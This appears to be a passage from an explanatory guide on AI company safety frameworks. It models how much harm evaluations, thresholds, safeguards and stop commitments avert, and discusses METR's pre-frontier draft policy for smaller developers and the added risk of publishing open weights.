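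| What the company has | Harm averted now | What it adds | Harm averted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations only | 0% | Thresholds, safeguards or a stop commitment | 0% |
| Evaluations only | 0% | Thresholds and safeguards | 49% |
| Evaluations only | 0% | Thresholds and a stop commitment | 73% |
| Everything except a stop commitment | 49% | A stop commitment | 78% |
| The same, but with vague thresholds (t = 0.3) | 16% | A stop commitment | 26% |
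| The same, but with vague thresholds (t = 0.3) | 16% | Clear thresholds | 49% |
| The same, but with excellent safeguards (s = 0.95) | 77% | A stop commitment | 81% |
| The same, but with excellent safeguards (s = 0.95) | 77% | Better evaluations (e = 0.99) | 85% |

A company that only tests its models gains nothing from adding any single part that depends on a trigger, so it should add thresholds and some response together. For the response, the company can write a stop commitment in a few weeks, while good safeguards may take a year or more to build.

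But a company with no safeguards might have to stop for that whole year, so its promise to stop may not be very reliable. If it would stop only 30% of the time, thresholds and a stop commitment would avert 24% of the harm, about half as much as thresholds and safeguards. With these values, the stop commitment is a better choice than safeguards only if the company would keep it more than 60% of the time.

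If the company can manage only one step, it should choose one outside the formula, ideally safeguards on every model. These need no trigger, and in the earlier example they averted 60% of the harm on their own. If they are too expensive, the company can publish its results, which might avert 18% of the harm if outsiders sometimes act on them.

For a company that already has clear thresholds and moderately good safeguards, a stop commitment is usually the best addition. It raises the share averted by 29 percentage points, while improving the safeguards from 0.6 to 0.8 would add only 16. If the company won't promise to stop indefinitely, a limited promise still helps. If it agrees to pause for up to two months, and that is long enough to fix the safeguards in half of cases, the commitment adds half as much, raising the share averted to 63%.

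The priorities change if the thresholds are vague, because a promise to stop when a model becomes too dangerous isn't much use if nobody can tell when that is. They also change if the safeguards are already excellent. The company would then rarely need to stop, and most of the remaining harm would come from dangers it failed to detect, so it should improve its tests.

Real companies won't know these probabilities accurately, and the formula leaves out the cost of each part. But a company can usually tell which part is weakest. Staff from Apollo or METR could help identify it if the company gave them access, since a company may overestimate its own willingness to stop.

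### Smaller developers

A small developer whose models are far behind the best ones has little reason to build expensive safeguards now. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a draft policy for such companies, with many blanks for them to fill in. It starts with cheap tests and low thresholds, and crossing a threshold triggers the more expensive parts.

The developer first tests its model on public benchmarks of general ability and of skills related to weapons, hacking and AI research. The model counts as "pre-frontier" only if it scores below a fixed limit on every benchmark and hasn't been specially trained on chemical or biological data. Otherwise, the full measures apply immediately. They include more thorough testing, stronger security and safeguards, and a halt to development if the developer can't confirm within four weeks that its security is good enough.

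This arrangement makes good use of weak tests. A multiple-choice biology test can't show that a model is dangerous, but a false alarm only leads the company to run a more careful evaluation, so the company can set the limits low. In its draft, METR recommends setting the limits for dangerous skills well below human experts' scores. It gives the experts' score on one test about laboratory protocols as 79%. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 57.4% on the same test.

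The company also estimates how its scores will rise as it uses more computing power, and shares these estimates with an outside auditor every three to six months. This gives it time to prepare safeguards before it crosses a threshold. A company that only finds out on the day it crosses one is committed to halting, because it doesn't have the safeguards that would let it continue.

The draft's reference scores are from 2024, when models were much less capable, so a developer's models would soon stop counting as pre-frontier unless it raised its limits to keep up with the frontier. Raising them for the dangerous skills would be a mistake, because a model's help with a biological weapon is no less useful when other models are more capable. A company a year behind the leaders in late 2026 could easily have a model more capable than Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic thought needed ASL-3 protections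 in May 2025.

Small developers that publish their models' weights need to be especially careful about stopping, because anyone who downloads the weights can get round most safeguards against misuse. In the formula, s is then close to zero, and nearly all the protection must come from detecting a danger and not releasing the model. The developer also can't take the weights back if it finds the danger later.

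METR doesn't intend the pre-frontier draft to be enough for companies building the most advanced models. METR's *Published company policies* describes its example frameworks as illustrations, not recommendations. A developer that needs more than the draft could move on to METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), which is based mainly on the EU code of practice. If it expects to sell a frontier model in Europe, it may have to do most of that work anyway.
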